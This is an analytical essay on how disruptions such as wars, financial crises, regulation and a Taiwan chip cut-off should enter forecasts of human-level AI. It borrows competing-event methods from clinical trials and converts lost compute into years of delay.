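The composite strategy suits someone who wants to know how long present conditions will last, whatever ends them. Its median is 5.3 years, and with constant hazard rates its curve is identical to the arrived-first curve. Adding any hazard therefore moves an arrived-first date earlier, which is another reason not to treat that date as a forecast about AI.

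The arrived-first forecast is not among the five options. It looks like the principal stratum strategy, but ICH distinguishes patients who *would* have an event under a given treatment from patients who did have it. Groups chosen by what actually happened may differ in other ways. In the arrived-first futures, for example, AI came sooner.

ICH also allows one trial to use different strategies for different events, and forecasters can do the same. A government deciding whether to restrict AI could ask for a forecast that assumes it won't, but that still accounts for recessions and wars, which it can't prevent just by deciding to.

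Some statisticians would reject most of these options. Bühler, Cook and Lawless (2022), in *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials*, follow three rules from earlier work by Andersen and Keiding: don't condition on the future, don't condition on having reached a state that nobody leaves (such as death), and "stick to the real world". The arrived-first forecast breaks the first rule, and the undisrupted forecast breaks the third. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, similarly argue that a world without the competing events is often impossible to imagine or of no scientific interest.

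This objection is strong for death, which no doctor can abolish, but weaker for AI because people decide whether some disruptions happen. A legislature can choose not to ban large training runs, so the date without a ban describes an outcome it could bring about. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives a useful test, whether there is a well-defined way to remove the event. The paper's example is a study of infections that patients catch in hospital, where going home is a competing event. A hospital could keep some patients in for longer, but keeping everyone in, including those who have recovered, is unrealistic.

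A war over Taiwan only partly passes this test. War could be avoided because deterrence worked, because relations improved, or because chip factories had moved elsewhere and the island mattered less. Each of these leaves the world with a different supply of chips, so "no war over Taiwan" covers several futures. A careful forecaster would specify which one they mean, or at least state the assumption that the chip supply stays on its present course.

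### A quiet decade and a decade with its disruptions removed

ICH gives an example of how easily a condition can be ambiguous. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean either that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Patients who don't need it are presumably healthier, so the two readings can give different results.

"If governments do not restrict AI" has the same problem. It could mean that governments leave AI unrestricted however powerful it becomes, or that AI never becomes powerful enough to worry them. Strong AI is likely to provoke regulation and rivalry between states, so a decade without either would be some evidence that AI had been weak.

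For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast track or a slow one. On the fast track, the hazard rate is 20% a year for AI and 6% a year for disruption, because rapid progress alarms people. On the slow track, the rates are 5% and 1%. If disruptions were impossible, the chance of AI within ten years would be 86% on the fast track and 39% on the slow one. The average is 63%, the same as Ada's.

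Now suppose someone learns only that the next ten years will contain no disruption, either before or after AI arrives. The chance of such a decade is 55% on the fast track and 90% on the slow one. Learning this therefore lowers the chance of being on the fast track from 50% to 38%, and the chance of AI within ten years from 63% to 57%. The chance of AI falls because a decade without disruption is more likely on the slow track, even though nothing in that decade delayed AI.

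A closer parallel to AI-driven disruption comes from engineering. Lindqvist discusses an example in which a maintenance crew uses what it knows about a component's condition to service it before it fails. The service date is therefore not independent of the date the component would have failed. Similarly, if a government halts AI because human-level systems look close, the date of the halt depends on when those systems would have arrived.

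An arrived-first forecast is safe to use if a disruption is as likely to precede AI in fast futures as in slow ones, because it is then identical to the undisrupted forecast. Likewise, if the crew in this example is equally likely to catch a component that would fail early and one that would fail late, the failures they miss are typical of all failures. FutureSearch argues that a later arrival gives governments more time to act, which would make the arrived-first date too early. The two forecasts would be closer if governments reacted only at the last moment, because they would then have as good a chance of stopping fast AI as slow AI.

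When AI itself provokes a disruption, a forecaster who excludes the disruption must also decide how far back to remove it. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident and governments respond with a two-year halt. The forecaster can assume that the accident never happened, or that it happened and nobody responded. ICH describes the same choice for a patient who stops taking a drug because of a side effect. The hypothetical trial can assume that the patient had no side effect, or that the patient kept taking the drug despite it. ICH sees limited value in either version unless it is clear why things would go differently in practice. For a government deciding how to respond to an accident, the version with the accident and no response is usually more useful.

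### Where to draw the line

**Size.** A forecaster can set the minimum size of a disruption by the delay it causes, such as one year, or by something observable, such as a 30% fall in the output of AI chips. A minimum delay is closer to what readers want to know, but nobody can check it afterwards, because that would require knowing when AI would have arrived without the disruption. An observable threshold is easier to check but will sometimes include events that cause little delay, such as a fall in chip output when companies already have large stocks. A reasonable compromise is to choose a minimum delay, work out roughly which observable events would cause it, and put those events in the question.

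A lower threshold has little effect on the undisrupted forecast, because removing a shock that delays AI by a month changes the date by only a month. It can have a large effect on the arrived-first forecast, because small shocks are common and each one rules out a future, however little it delayed AI.

Whether a collapse in AI investment counts as a disruption depends on its cause. Investment could collapse because of a banking crisis, which is a disruption, or because new models have stopped improving. A forecaster who excludes the second kind of collapse also excludes some of the chance that human-level AI is hard to build. For clinical trials, ICH similarly suggests recording why an event happened as well as whether it did, since a patient who stops taking a drug because it is toxic is different from one who stops because it isn't working.

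**Shortages and gradual regulation.** A chip shortage belongs in the undisrupted forecast if it comes from demand growing faster than supply, but not if it comes from a blockade. Gradual regulation is harder to place. Ten rules that each delay AI by two months would together delay it by twenty months, though none would reach a one-year threshold alone. The best solution is to measure their combined effect relative to the rules in force on a stated date. Similarly, if a clinical trial defines the treatment as a new drug plus an existing one "dosed as required", a change in the existing drug's dose is not an intercurrent event.

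A condition should have a start date and an end date. Without an end date, respondents have to suppose that peace and stable markets last forever. "Until AI arrives" is a poor substitute for a date, because many people will take it as an instruction to discard futures in which a disruption comes before AI, and so will give the arrived-first forecast.

Some shocks could bring AI forward, such as a race between governments that leads to a huge public programme. Suppose such an event has a hazard rate of 3% a year and doubles the hazard rate of AI from then on. Adding it to Ada's forecast moves her median from 6.9 years to 6.4. If she excluded wars and crashes but kept the public programme, her 6.4 years would describe a world in which shocks can speed AI up but not delay it. Defining a disruption as an event that moves the date by at least a year in either direction avoids this. A forecaster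 can still exclude only the shocks that delay AI, but should state that choice.

**The chance of what is left out.** A forecaster who publishes a date that excludes war should also publish the chance of war next to it. Young and colleagues recommend the equivalent practice in medicine, which is to report deaths from other causes alongside deaths from the disease being studied. They imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. It would appear to prevent deaths from prostate cancer, and only the figures for heart disease would show why. A real trial of oestrogen therapy that they reanalysed had a milder version of this problem. In the high-dose group, 26 patients died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 in the placebo group. The cancer figures alone would be misleading, because 89 patients died in each group of about 125.

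### A bad condition and a better one

This wording leaves nearly every choice to the respondent:

> When will AGI arrive, assuming no major disruptions?

It doesn't define AGI or "major", and it has no dates. It also doesn't say whether to imagine the disruptions away or to discard the futures that contain them. The following version asks for an undisrupted forecast:

> By what year do you see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an AI company will have a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation?
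>
> Suppose that none of these events happens between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050:
>
> - a war, blockade or natural disaster that cuts world output of advanced AI chips by more than 30% for at least six months;
> - a financial crisis that cuts the leading AI companies' spending on compute by more than 30% within a year;
> - new laws, treaties or agreements between companies that together cut the compute available for frontier AI research by more than 30%, compared with the rules in force on 1 January 2027;
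> - a pandemic or other catastrophe that stops most AI researchers from working for at least six months;
> - a government programme that raises the compute available for frontier AI research by more than 50% within a year.
>
> Suppose this even if AI progress would normally provoke these events, and do not treat their absence as a sign that AI is weak. Allow for smaller shocks, ordinary shortages, disappointing research results and anything after 2050 as you expect them to happen.
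>
> Separately, what is the chance that at least one of the listed events will in fact happen before such a system exists?

Another forecaster could reasonably choose different thresholds from 30%, 50% and six months. The wording is also too long for a quick survey. If only one sentence of explanation fits, it should be the one about events that AI progress would provoke, because respondents are unlikely to make that assumption on their own.

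## Turning lost compute, money or researchers into years of delay

A forecaster who has decided which disruptions count still needs to estimate how many years each would delay human-level AI. Shocks are reported in other units, such as the share of chip output lost or the fall in investment. Converting these into years depends on how far AI still has to go, how fast it was progressing before the shock, and whether it returns to that speed afterwards.

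### Freezes, losses and slower growth

Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much compute as the leading developers have now, and their compute grows fourfold a year. AI then arrives after ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4, or 5.0 years. A shock can delay it in three ways:

- A freeze stops growth for a while, after which it resumes at the old rate. The delay equals the length of the freeze, so a one-year freeze adds 1.0 year.
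- A one-off loss removes some of the compute, and growth then continues at the old rate. After losing 90%, developers must grow tenfold to get back to where they were, which adds ln 10 ÷ ln 4, or 1.7 years.
- A lower growth rate removes nothing, but each later year adds less. If compute only doubles each year, growth is half as fast as before, because two doublings make a fourfold increase. AI takes 10.0 years, so the delay is 5.0 years.

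Slower compute growth causes the longest delay if it lasts. A one-off loss of compute adds the same number of years however far away human-level AI is, whereas halving the growth rate, from fourfold to twofold a year, doubles the remaining wait. A single disaster would have to destroy 99.9% of developers' compute to add five years. If growth recovers, the delay is shorter. Each year of twofold growth adds half a year, so a slowdown has to last 3.3 years to cause as much delay as losing 90% of compute.

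The same arithmetic applies to a whole forecast. Suppose Ada's hazard rate of 10% a year reflects her uncertainty about how much compute AI needs, and nothing else matters. A shock that strikes now would change her dates as follows:

| Shock | Arrival if AI needs 1,000 times more compute | Ada's median | Ada's 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
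| One-year freeze | 6.0 years | 7.9 years | 24 years |
| Loss of 90% | 6.6 years | 8.6 years | 25 years |
| Growth halved for good | 10.0 years | 13.9 years | 46 years |

A freeze or a loss delays every date by the same amount. Slower growth delays later dates more, which stretches the distribution.

With fourfold annual growth, a one-off loss has to reach 75% to cause a full year's delay, and a 30% loss causes a delay of only three months. The 30% thresholds in the sample question above would therefore include many events that cause less than a year's delay, unless growth also stayed slow afterwards.

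A cut in spending usually causes less delay than losing the same percentage of chips, because existing chips keep running. To quadruple their compute in a year, developers must buy three new chips for every one they own (or the equivalent in better chips). If they buy half as many as planned, their compute grows 2.5-fold, which sets them back four months. If they buy none, their compute stops growing. A fall in investment is therefore most damaging when it lasts for years.

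### From compute to time horizons

This arithmetic leaves out improvements in algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. With 3.5-fold improvement added to the growth in compute, the 1,000-fold gap closes in 2.6 years. Halving the growth of compute delays that by 0.9 years if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, or by 2.6 years if their improvement slows in proportion.

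Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms do slow down, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Their model has two equations. The first says that the time horizon *Y*, here at 50% success, depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

The second gives the rate at which algorithms improve, where *E* is the compute used for experiments:

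d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The result follows in four steps:

1. Better algorithms and more training compute have the same effect on *Y*. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore the sum of their growth rates, multiplied by a number *γ* that says how strongly the horizon responds.
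2. The growth rate of algorithms settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. If it were higher, ideas would become harder to find faster than the extra experiments could make up for.
3. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth rate of the time horizon is then *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) times the growth rate of total research compute.
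4. From 2019 to 2025 both growth rates were roughly constant, so the multiplier was too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The history in step 4 can't show that compute was the cause, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years have growth rates in a constant ratio. The causal claim comes from the second equation, in which only experimental compute drives new ideas.

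Whitfill and colleagues tested a different part of the theory, whether *γ* is constant. If it is, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for models with the same algorithms. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing each family its own level on each benchmark (R-squared of 0.906).

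The line flattened at the top, possibly because the Llama developers trained their small and large models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the time horizon 2.8 times as long. This is reasonable support for a constant *γ*, but it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

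The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, as reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under this projection, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend simply continues. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years, because more of the progress needed for them happens before the slowdown starts.

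If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer. A curve that allows *γ* to fall as compute grows fits slightly better (R-squared of 0.972) and puts the delay to the one-week milestone at seven years.

### If AI can speed up research without more compute

The main assumption is that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. If it can, for example by suggesting better ideas to test with the same number of experiments, a compute slowdown causes less delay and may cause almost none. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

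They also tried a version in which research depends on people as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, close to the original 50%. But AI could make the effective research workforce grow much faster. If it grew tenfold a year, with compute growing fourfold a year and their other values kept the same, the cut would be 28%. A milestone that needs a time horizon 100 times as long as today's would then be delayed by 1.2 years, compared with 3.8 in the original model.

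Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a group that tracks the inputs to AI, think the original assumption is more likely to be right. In a 2025 podcast, they agreed that if the growth of compute fell to a tenth of its current rate, algorithmic progress would probably do the same. They added that if they were wrong, algorithms would become by far the most important driver of progress.

The evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. The estimate ranged from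 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This makes a seven-year delay from slower growth alone look too long. It doesn't refute the second equation, which is about compute for experiments. Experimental compute may have grown faster than training compute, as Tadepalli suspects.

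The assumption also affects which kind of shock causes the most delay. If AI systems do most of the research and need few new chips to keep improving, slower growth in compute causes little delay, but losing the chips they already run on would still cause a long delay.

### The 2025 projection against 2026 data

It is too early to test OpenAI's compute projection, since the slowdown it projects doesn't start until about 2028. In mid-2026 Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote that he expected more investment in AI than he had expected in December. If he is right, the slowdown may come later than Whitfill and colleagues supposed.

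The starting point is out of date. Time horizons doubled about every seven months up to 2025, and Cotra (2026) calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this trend would have led to a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

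If a working week is 40 hours and the success rate is 50%, AI is at least eight months ahead of the old trend. A month of work, about 167 hours, is then two doublings away. Those two doublings would take seven months at the recent pace or 14 at the old one, so AI would reach the milestone between mid-2027 and early 2028. That is before the slowdown, so the projected four-year delay to this milestone would not happen.

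The delay is harder to dismiss at 80% reliability. In the spring, METR measured the Mythos preview's time horizon at that reliability as just over three hours, nearly six doublings short of a month of work. AI would reach a month around the end of 2027 at the recent pace of doubling, but not until 2029 at the old pace.

The faster doubling is also a problem for the theory. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute must have gone from growing about 3.3-fold a year to growing about tenfold. Kokotajlo suggested another cause in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published its model. From 2024, AI companies put rapidly growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing that amount so quickly once reinforcement learning takes most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall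 back towards its long-run average.

Some of the change may come from the measurements. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, though the November tests include longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 includes that easy stretch, so it may exaggerate how much further progress a given amount of compute will produce.

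Time horizons on benchmarks are also longer than those in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take between one and a half and three years. Forecasts of AI that can do a month of real work should therefore still allow for a compute slowdown from 2028.

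### Slower growth without a shock

Compute growth may slow even if nothing goes wrong. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they can't be sure of the returns. They are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each round also takes longer than the one before, because larger projects involve slower kinds of construction:

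| What developers must do | Investment | Time from plan to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

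Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to this lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035 if the delays accumulate from one round to the next. If each tenfold increase delayed the date by only one year, it would be about 2032.

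The size of the effect is uncertain. The same article also mentions 8 months per tenfold increase, and says 4 months is plausible. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and a determined government could shorten other projects. Investors might also learn to judge returns before a model is in use. *AI 2030*, another Epoch AI report, argues that exponential growth in compute can continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

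Longer lead times belong in the undisrupted forecast, but by slowing compute growth they also lengthen the delay from any later shock. Losing 90% of compute causes a delay of 1.7 years when compute grows fourfold a year, 2.4 years when it grows 2.6-fold and 2.9 years when it grows 2.2-fold. A forecaster who expects ordinary growth to slow should use the slower rate to convert losses into years.

### How other models respond to compute

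METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* calculates research output from compute and labour, each raised to a power. The power for compute is between about 0.5 and 0.9, so losing 90% of compute would immediately cut research output to between a third and an eighth. The power for labour is between 0.1 and 0.35, so losing half the researchers would cut output by only 6–22%. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour much more weight, and with it the same loss of researchers could cut output by 37%. The delay from a pandemic or a ban on foreign researchers is therefore much less certain than the delay from a loss of chips.

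In METR's tests of its model inputs, the 2032 date was most sensitive to how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how readily better AI leads to more automation. The split between labour and compute made little difference, because both grow fast. The tests keep compute on a fixed schedule, so they don't cover a shock to it.

METR doesn't expect slower growth in compute alone to stop progress. The note describes "hitting a wall" as slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, combined with no architectural breakthroughs and nothing new for laboratories to spend their resources on.

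When the AI Futures Project replaced its first model in December 2025, it projected slower growth in compute and staff, which moved its date for a superhuman coder about one year later. Including the compute needed for experiments, which the old model had ignored, added about another year. These delays are much shorter than most of those that Whitfill and colleagues project, partly because AI in the AI Futures model takes over part of the research and makes up for some of the missing compute. In mid-2026 the group began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which lets it predict the effect of policies that reduce compute.

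### Catch-up

So far, progress after a shock has resumed at its old rate. It may go faster for a time, as developers make up lost ground.

The closer AI is when a shock hits, the less time developers have to recover. Suppose they lose 90% of their compute, then increase what remains eightfold a year, twice the usual multiple, until they are back on their old path. Catching up takes 3.3 years. If AI was five years away before the loss, it still arrives on time. If it was 1.7 years away, it arrives 0.6 years late, compared with 1.7 years late if compute had grown only at the usual rate.

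How much developers can catch up after a shock depends on what accumulates during it. If factories keep making chips during an agreed pause, developers can use the stockpile when work resumes, so progress could rebound quickly. Investors may also hold on to money they would otherwise have spent, and researchers elsewhere may publish useful ideas. But a factory left idle for a year can make up the lost output only if it has spare capacity. If a war over Taiwan destroyed the factories, replacing them could take four or five years.

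Algorithms should recover faster than factories. In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, a developer that has fallen behind improves its algorithms faster than usual because it still has easier ideas left to find. If compute for experiments returns to its old path, the gap in algorithms keeps halving. Each halving takes only months while compute grows at its current rate.

Catch-up can also shorten the time between milestones. Kokotajlo thinks that if full automation of coding comes late, superintelligence may follow extremely quickly, because so much compute will have accumulated by then. A shock could therefore delay the first milestone by several years and the later ones by less.

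### Kurzweil's unbroken curve

If developers always caught up completely, wars and depressions would have no lasting effect on the progress of computing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, claims that they had none in the twentieth century. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charts how much computation a fixed sum of money could buy from about 1900 onwards. He argues that this amount grew exponentially through both world wars and the Great Depression.

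The data show enormous growth over the century, which no shock ended, but not a steady trend. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found a major break around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and very rapid progress after. In Kurzweil's own figures, the doubling time also fell, from three years before 1950 to one year by the end of the century. The war may have been a shock that helped speed computing up, since the British and American governments paid for early electronic computers such as Colossus and ENIAC.

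Delays that would matter a lot to a forecaster can be too small to see on a logarithmic chart. If a chart 12 centimetres tall shows a trillionfold rise, each centimetre represents a factor of ten. If computing doubles every three years, a complete five-year halt leaves it about 3.2 times lower than it would have been, which is half a centimetre on the chart. Nobody could see a gap that small before 1940, because there are only a few machines to plot from each decade and some were much better value than others.

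The chart also measures the best machine's value for money, which is the wrong measure for many shocks. A depression can halve the number of machines people buy without making the best one worse value. AI developers need a large total amount of compute, so a fall in purchases would delay them even if chips kept getting cheaper.

Kurzweil's curve is therefore good evidence against a shock no worse than the world wars stopping computing for several decades, but it provides no evidence against a five-year delay, which would move Ada's median from late 2033 to late 2038.

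## War and the loss of chip supply

A war or blockade over Taiwan is the most obvious single event that could delay AI by several years. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It governs itself, but China claims it and has never ruled out taking it by force. The length of the delay would depend on what happened to Taiwan's chip factories and on how far developers could get with the chips they already had.

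### What comes from Taiwan

An AI chip starts in a foundry, a factory that prints other companies' designs onto discs of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90% of the world's advanced foundry work. In April, Taipei Times (2026) covered a report that found nearly all AI computing power depends on a single Taiwanese foundry. Nvidia's chips supply 60% of that power, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei supply only a small share.

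TSMC opened a factory in Arizona in late 2024. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report, cites an analyst's estimate that the factory makes about 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, using processes about two generations newer. TSMC still ships the Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would interrupt their supply too.

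This dependence is shrinking slowly. On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the site will eventually have 12 factories, at least two for packaging. TSMC puts its total commitment at $265 billion, though President Trump announced $365 billion at the ceremony (Focal News, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure*, 2026). The second factory should open by the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment will start going into the third in September 2027. In June, TSMC also signed a ten-year packaging agreement with the American company Amkor (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026).

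In 2024, Arizona was expected to make about a fifth of the world's most advanced chips by 2030, according to Michigan Public (2025). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

In an emergency, TSMC's Arizona factory could become more important to AI than its size would imply, because a government could reserve all its output for AI chips. The factory also makes phone and computer processors, including millions for Apple. If AI chips normally took a third of TSMC's advanced wafers, Arizona alone could replace about 30% of those wafers. But the chips would be usable only if someone outside Taiwan could package them, so the packaging plants may matter as much as the new foundries.

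### Why a cut-off is a freeze

Installed chips would keep working, so a cut-off would mostly stop the stock of compute from growing, and only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processors about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. Up to two months' supply could therefore still reach customers if it had already left Taiwan.

A small remaining supply of chips would shorten the delay only a little. If developers' compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, receiving only a tenth of the planned chips for one year would still set them back about ten months.

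The state of the industry when supply returns matters much more. Suppose a blockade stops all deliveries for a year, but the industry keeps expanding and resumes deliveries at the level it had planned for the second year. Without the blockade, developers' compute would have grown from 1 unit to 4 and then to 16. With it, they still have 1 unit after the first year, but they receive the 12 units planned for the second, for a total of 13. The blockade has then delayed them by less than two months. If output instead restarts at its old level and grows from there, they remain a full year behind.

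A real blockade would probably fall between these cases. Construction in Taiwan would slow or stop, while work continued in Arizona and engineers went on improving chip designs. Factories elsewhere would have little spare capacity. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an analysis from early 2026, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that chips, rather than electricity, already limit the building of AI data centres. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, but he expected this to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little to output in 2027.

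Developers could partly offset the freeze by moving chips from serving customers to research. If they split their compute evenly between the two, moving the customer half would double research compute, equal to six months of growth at the usual rate. They could do this only once, and they would lose the revenue that pays for everything else. Customers would also pay more for access to existing chips if new ones were unavailable, so a company might instead move chips from research to customers unless a government ordered it not to. The leading developers could also buy or rent chips from other owners, so their own compute might keep growing after the world's total had stopped.

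Better algorithms would help for longer. In the earlier thousandfold example, which put AI 2.6 years away, each year of the freeze delays AI by a little over six months if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, and by a full year if they stall. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the delay per year of freeze is between these two, and gets closer to a full year the longer the freeze lasts.

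### How long the delay could be

Replacing Taiwan's factories means moving chip designs to another manufacturer or building new factories. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives, but Stratechery notes that it takes years to get a chip working on a new company's process. TSMC's chief executive says a new factory takes two to three years, and Epoch AI earlier estimated four to five for an advanced one. A war would probably lengthen both, since TSMC's best engineers and many of its suppliers are in Taiwan.

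The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far more pessimistic one that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

This table applies the thousandfold example to a range of cut-offs that begin immediately. It assumes that no new chips arrive during a cut-off and that compute then grows at its old rate from where it stopped.

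| What happens | Time without new chips | Delay if algorithms keep improving | Delay if algorithms stall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockade that leaves the factories intact | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Factories lost, rivals catch up quickly | 20 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| Factories lost, new ones needed | 5 years | 2.6 years | 5 years |
| Engineers and suppliers lost as well | 15 years | 2.9 years | 15 years |

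In the last row, the lower figure is only 2.9 years because algorithms alone would close the gap in 5.5 years, long before chip supply recovered. The 15-year estimate is probably too pessimistic for AI, because it predates the opening of the Arizona factory and AI developers could outbid most other buyers for whatever chips the world still made. If the war destroys the factories, a delay of one to five years seems most plausible. Ben's five-year halt is at the top of that range.

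The delay also depends on how close human-level AI is. If it were one year away on the same assumptions, algorithmic progress alone could produce it in 2.1 years. A cut-off of any length would then delay it by at most about 13 months, provided algorithms kept improving at full speed.

These figures could be too low if the war reached the data centres, because developers would lose chips they already had. Commenters on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a scenario in which the wars over Ukraine and Iran merge with one over Taiwan, point out that attacks on power grids and an end to trade between America and China would slow AI in both countries. The figures could be too high if Chinese developers kept going. According to the essay on war timelines, China's own chip factories would probably suffer less than Taiwan's, although their chips are not yet competitive. Human-level AI arrives when anyone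 builds it, so Chinese progress would limit the delay caused by America's loss of chips.

### How likely a war is

Published probabilities of conflict over Taiwan cover different events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Forecasted Questions* (2025) whether China's military would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. On Metaculus, casens (2022) asked only about invasion in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* Another Metaculus question, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), covers blockades and drew only 90 forecasters.

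There are also betting markets on an invasion. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks a real-money market on Polymarket that pays out if China begins an offensive meant to take control of any inhabited part of Taiwan's territory. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* uses play money. The last column of the table below gives the constant hazard rate that would produce each probability.

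| Event | Source and date | Chance | Hazard rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | RAND Forecasting Initiative, Nov 2025 | 1% | 2% |
| Full-scale invasion before 2028 | Metaculus question by casens, Nov 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Offensive to take any inhabited part by the end of 2027 | Polymarket, via Orrery, July 2026 | 13% | 10% |
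| Full-scale invasion before 2030 | Manifold, May 2026 | 32% | 11% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 40% | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 70% | 13% |

The highest rate is more than six times the lowest. This is probably partly because forecasters expect the danger to come later, so they give a low answer to a six-month question. American officials also see an invasion before 2028 as increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 October. President Xi told his military to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has delayed its preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. China also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials think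 the risk will rise from then on if the ruling party wins again.

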